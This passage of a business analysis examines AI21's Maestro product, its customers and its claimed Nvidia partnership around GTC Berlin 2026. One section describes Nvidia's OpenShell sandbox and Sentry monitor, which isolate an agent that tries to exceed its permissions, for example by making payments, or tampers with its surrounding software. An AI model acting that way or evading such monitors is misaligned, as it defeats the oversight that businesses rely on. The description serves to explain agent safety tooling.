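AI21 has named few companies that use Maestro. The clearest case is Nebius, one of the customers that signed contracts to deploy it. In April, just after Shoham had described Maestro to CTech, it asked him who AI21's customers were, and he named the retailer Fnac and the bank One Zero. Fnac first used AI21's technology to write product descriptions and later to draft thousands of replies to customers with problems such as a faulty vacuum cleaner. Both companies were customers before Maestro existed, and Fnac is known to have used Jamba. All of AI21's business customers had access to Maestro by August 2025, but neither that nor Shoham's answer shows that Fnac or One Zero had moved to it.

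Ynet and Calcalist both list the Wix agreement as a partnership, separate from the customer contracts, but neither gives its price, its length or what Wix will use Maestro for. Wix could be paying for Maestro, offering it to owners of Wix sites and sharing the income with AI21, or testing it. Building websites would be a reasonable use, since an agent doing this has to write text, choose images and produce code, and a different model may be best for each.

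In April, about a month before AI21 announced the partnership, CTech asked Shoham about the fall in Wix's share price. He said he didn't know Wix's business in detail. He may have been protecting a negotiation, or Goshen may have been handling it. If he simply didn't know much about Wix, the agreement was probably still at an early stage when AI21 presented it as part of its new start.

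## GTC Berlin and what it means to be an Nvidia partner

A recommendation from Nvidia could help AI21 far more than its agreement with Wix, since almost every company that runs AI on a large scale deals with Nvidia in some way. Jensen Huang reportedly called AI21 a key partner in a speech at GTC Berlin on 21 October 2026, but neither the Associated Press nor Globes quotes the phrase in its account of the speech, and the phrase's source is unclear. The best evidence of a partnership is the list of 22 firms that Nvidia published that day. No contract, investment or joint product has come to light since.

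### The speech

GTC Berlin lasted from 20 to 22 October and offered more than 100 sessions, according to Nvidia (2026). Huang gave the main speech on the second day to about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists at the Tempodrom, a hall in central Berlin. Shahaf (2026), who was there for Ynet, wrote that they applauded his every sentence. Some protesters held up a banner urging Huang to "clean up" his business. *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* (Liang, 2026) identifies them as Greenpeace. Huang promised to talk to them later and asked the guards not to be rough.

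Much of the speech was a sales pitch for European data centres. McHugh noted that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% in the United States. Huang's answer was the DSX Pod, which *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) describes as a factory-built, modular data centre. It arrives in a box like a shipping container, and Huang said it would cut the time to set up a data centre from months to days. The buyer would still need a site, permits and a great deal of electricity, and getting these can take years.

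Globes' *Nvidia unveils Israel-developed AI agent protection architecture* (2026) describes the other main announcement, a way to stop agents from doing things they should not. Suppose a company wants an agent to check its suppliers' invoices. An administrator lets the agent read the invoice folder and write to the accounts team, but not make payments. A free program called OpenShell then runs the agent in a "sandbox", where it can reach only what the administrator has allowed. A second program, Sentry, watches the agent from a separate chip, BlueField-4, and can isolate the agent within milliseconds if it tries to make a payment. Even if the agent tampered with the software around it, it would still have to get past Sentry.

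Huang said an agent's permissions had to change every time it started, because they depend on the task and on the employee who assigns it. Shahaf said more than 100 companies had already adopted the technology, and pointed out that Huang did not say whether it would prevent the next attack by an out-of-control AI.

Huang also presented a humanoid robot that Nvidia had developed with the German company Agile Robots. Liang reports that a robot demonstration revealed problems with movement and with understanding and reliably carrying out instructions. The speech ended with a row of small robotic ducks, which apparently followed their instructions.

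The partners Huang mentioned often were Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Audi. All three are far larger than AI21, and at least two had a specific project with Nvidia. The day before the speech, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* that Mercedes-Benz was developing self-driving technology with Nvidia and that Siemens had agreed to work with it on factories run by AI.

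### Did Huang name AI21?

Shahaf wrote that Huang presented Israeli companies that Nvidia works with, and AI21 may have been one of them. But there were other candidates. Vaizberg (וייזברג, 2026), in *בעשרות מיליארדי ד'*, a Hebrew preview of the conference in Globes, picked out the exhibitors Decart, VAST Data and WEKA.

Globes' English article about the speech doesn't mention AI21, which suggests that Huang gave the company no special praise. The reporter attended as Nvidia's guest and looked for an Israeli angle, describing at some length how Nvidia's Israeli engineers had developed the BlueField-4 chip. AI21 was among Israel's best-known start-ups and had dismissed 60% of its staff five months earlier. If Huang had singled it out as a key partner, she would probably have mentioned it. She could more easily have missed or ignored its name on a crowded slide.

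Nvidia's blog post from the day of the speech is firmer evidence, but it supports a more modest claim. In it, Briski lists AI21 in connection with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open language models. The firms on the list do "post-training", which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. An insurer, for example, might train a Nemotron model on several thousand past claims with the correct decisions, so that it learns to sort new ones the same way, and then run the adapted model on its own computers. AI21 is well qualified for this work, but 21 other firms are on the same list.

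The summary of Gilad's November interview refers to Nvidia's "embrace" (*hibuk* in Hebrew, literally "hug") of AI21's new product. A journalist could use that word for a signed contract, a joint product or brief praise on stage, so it confirms that Nvidia approved of something but doesn't show what Nvidia did.

Most likely, AI21's name appeared on a slide or in the published list, and someone later turned this into personal praise from Huang. Reports of the unfinished $300 million round had similarly turned into reports of a completed one. Huang may still have called AI21 a "key partner", and a full recording of the speech would show whether he did.

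### The many kinds of partner

Nvidia uses the word "partner" for very different relationships. Huang opened Nvidia's much larger conference in San Jose in March 2026 by drawing attention to the company's partners, and the event had more than 450 sponsors, according to Nvidia (2026). CRN's *AI Innovation Unveiled* (2026) picked out 14 "vendor partners" there, companies whose own products work with Nvidia's. A maker of workstations that contain Nvidia chips counts as a partner, and so does the German government, which signed a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia two days before the Berlin speech. Such memorandums usually record what the two sides hope to do without binding them to do it. Germany's economy ministry gave no details of this one.

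Nvidia bought shares in AI21's 2023 funding round but has not published the amount. A $20 million investment, for example, would have bought about 1.4% of the company at its $1.4 billion valuation. A shareholder of that size profits if the company does well, but it normally has no duty to invest again, buy the company's products or recommend them. When AI21 denied acquisition talks in January, it already described Nvidia as a partner as well as an investor, so the two apparently had some business relationship well before Berlin.

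AI21 has also used Nvidia's chips, and designed the first Jamba to fit on one. In this relationship the partner is the one paying, either to Nvidia or to a cloud company that has already paid Nvidia. AI21 probably became a smaller customer after May, because a company needs far fewer chips once it stops training new language models from scratch.

Many start-ups call themselves Nvidia partners because they belong to Inception, its free support programme. Members get training, hardware discounts and introductions to investors, and Nvidia takes no shares in return. Membership costs Nvidia little, so it is only weak evidence that Nvidia values a company's technology. It is unclear whether AI21 is a member.

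There is no sign that Nvidia resells Maestro, for example as part of its AI Enterprise suite, and pays AI21 a fixed fee or a share of the income. Such an arrangement would matter a great deal, because AI21 would then reach customers without rebuilding the sales team it dismissed in May.

The Nemotron list describes a fifth arrangement, which best fits the evidence from Berlin. A customer downloads Nvidia's model for free and pays AI21 to adapt it. This doesn't require Nvidia to pay AI21 or AI21 to promise Nvidia any sales. AI21 earns a fee, and Nvidia can gain because the customer will probably run the adapted model on Nvidia's chips.

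AI21's experience suits it to this work. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine attention layers, Mamba layers and a mixture of experts, as Jamba did in 2024, and few companies have trained large models of this kind. AI21 also stopped competing with Nemotron when it stopped selling Jamba. The restructuring may therefore have made AI21 a more useful partner for Nvidia, even though the company is now much smaller.

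### What Nvidia gains from agent software

Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and agents need a lot of them. A chatbot may run a language model once to answer a question, while an agent may run several models dozens of times to finish one task. Nvidia therefore has good reason to help businesses use agents, even when it gives the software away. OpenShell is free, but the full protection Huang described in Berlin also requires a BlueField-4 chip.

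Maestro fits this plan less well, because it is supposed to make agents cheaper, partly by using less computing. In the earlier example, a good combination of models cut the cost of a task from 40 cents to 15. If Nvidia's share of the cost stayed the same, the customer would have to run about 2.7 times as many tasks for Nvidia to earn as much as before. That could easily happen, since many tasks that are too expensive at 40 cents are worth doing at 15. But if a bank has a fixed number of loan contracts to review, Nvidia earns less.

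Nvidia gains more clearly when an optimiser moves work to Nemotron from a private model that runs on a competitor's chips, such as Google's. Nvidia describes how this can work in a blog post about LangChain, a software company that tuned its Deep Agents "harness", the software that manages a model's tools and steps, for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The combination was the most accurate of the open models on LangChain's own benchmark and cost a tenth as much per run as the leading closed models. Both companies had an interest in a good result, but they named a model, a product and a benchmark. A similar test of Maestro with Nemotron would be much better evidence of a working partnership than a place on a list.

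OpenShell, which limits the harm an agent can do, could also work with Maestro, which is meant to make the agent succeed more often. OpenShell's permissions would restrict the configurations Maestro could choose. If a company banned one of the three search tools in the earlier example, 3,000 of the 4,500 configurations would remain, and Maestro would have to find the best of those. It would also have to search again whenever a change in permissions removed a tool the agent relied on.

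Nvidia may become a competitor too. In September 2026, Gilad reported in Globes that Nvidia had launched an open-source tool for monitoring agents and testing them before they run. The tool is meant for safety, while Maestro compares success, cost and speed, but both depend on running an agent many times and recording what it does. A company that already has those records is part of the way to recommending a better configuration. Globes saw OpenShell as a similar threat to Israeli security companies, because Nvidia wants protection to be built into the computing system, not bought separately from another company.

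### The $10 billion for Europe

Nvidia also invests in companies that use its chips. McHugh reports Huang as saying that it had invested $10 billion in European start-ups and partners in the past year. But Vaizberg, writing the day before, described nearly $10 billion in "investments and commitments" to companies and institutions. Stanciuc also calls the sum a commitment and includes four German start-ups that Nvidia still only intended to back. So part of the $10 billion had been promised but not yet invested, though neither Vaizberg nor Stanciuc shows how much. The total is about a sixth of the $60 billion in cash that Calcalist attributed to Nvidia at the end of 2025.

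Critics call this kind of financing circular because some of the money comes back to Nvidia as sales. Suppose Nvidia buys $100 million of shares in a start-up, which spends $60 million of it on Nvidia chips that cost $15 million to make. Nvidia reports $60 million in revenue and $45 million in gross profit. It does not subtract the $100 million from its profit, because it owns shares bought for that amount. But it has paid out $115 million in cash and received $60 million. If the start-up prospers, the shares may more than make up the difference. If it fails, Nvidia loses both the investment and a customer, and the earlier sales will have made demand for its chips look stronger than it was. Makers of telephone equipment got into serious trouble around 2000 by lending customers the money to buy their products.

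Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to financial analysts in November 2025. It said it did not rely on financing customers to increase its revenue and that its investments were small compared with its sales. This is a reasonable defence of the company as a whole, but it does not show how much any particular customer depends on Nvidia's money.

Nebius fills its data centres with chips from Nvidia, one of its investors. This arrangement is circular, but Meta and Microsoft pay Nebius with their own money, so much of the demand for the chips is real. The risk of such an arrangement is greater with a start-up that has few customers and would not have bought the chips without Nvidia's investment.

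AI21 hardly matters to this debate. It presumably spent some of the $208 million it raised in 2023 on Nvidia chips, directly or through a cloud company, but the entire round was tiny by Nvidia's standards. AI21 is also Israeli, so it would probably not count towards the European total.

### AI21 and the partners with contracts

On 30 November, six weeks after the Berlin speech, Nvidia (2026) announced a group of new data centres in Israel. Four partners (Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI) are to install more than 200,000 Nvidia chips there in stages until 2030. Israeli start-ups, researchers and larger companies will be able to train and run models on the chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $6 billion, or $1.5 billion per partner if split equally.

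A day later Nvidia announced that Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's desktop agent, Arc, will include OpenShell (Delgado, 2026, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*). Both companies make agents that people use directly, whereas AI21 works on other companies' agents, so AI21 was a less obvious choice for this announcement.

| Partner | What Nvidia announced or described | What it involves | Source |
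|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius, SDS AI | Data centres in Israel | More than 200,000 Nvidia chips by 2030 | Nvidia |
| Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo, Reflex Aerospace | Planned investments in Germany | Money from Nvidia | Stanciuc |
| Perplexity, ServiceNow | OpenShell for their agents | Nvidia's software in named products | Delgado |
| LangChain | Agent software tuned for Nemotron 3 Ultra | A joint result on a benchmark | Nvidia |
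| AI21 | One of 22 firms that adapt Nemotron | Work for customers, with no published sales or results | Briski |

AI21 has the least to show for its partnership with Nvidia of the companies in the table, partly because a company of 70 people is too small to build a data centre. But LangChain, also a software company, has a specific, measurable project with Nvidia, and two start-ups, Mirelo and Avelios Medical, attracted new investments. AI21 nearly secured one itself in 2025.

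The label could still help AI21 find customers. A bank that has never heard of Maestro may be more willing to try it after seeing AI21's name on Nvidia's website, particularly if the bank already uses Nemotron. The effect is probably modest, because the bank will also see 21 other names there and is likely to ask each firm for prices and examples of its work.

AI21 may benefit more from Nebius than from Nvidia's praise. Nebius agreed in May to build Maestro into its cloud services, and it will now have many more chips to rent out in Israel, AI21's home country. If an Israeli hospital rents some of them to run an agent, Nebius can offer it Maestro too. AI21 would earn more from this growth if Nebius pays it by usage, but not if the fee is fixed.
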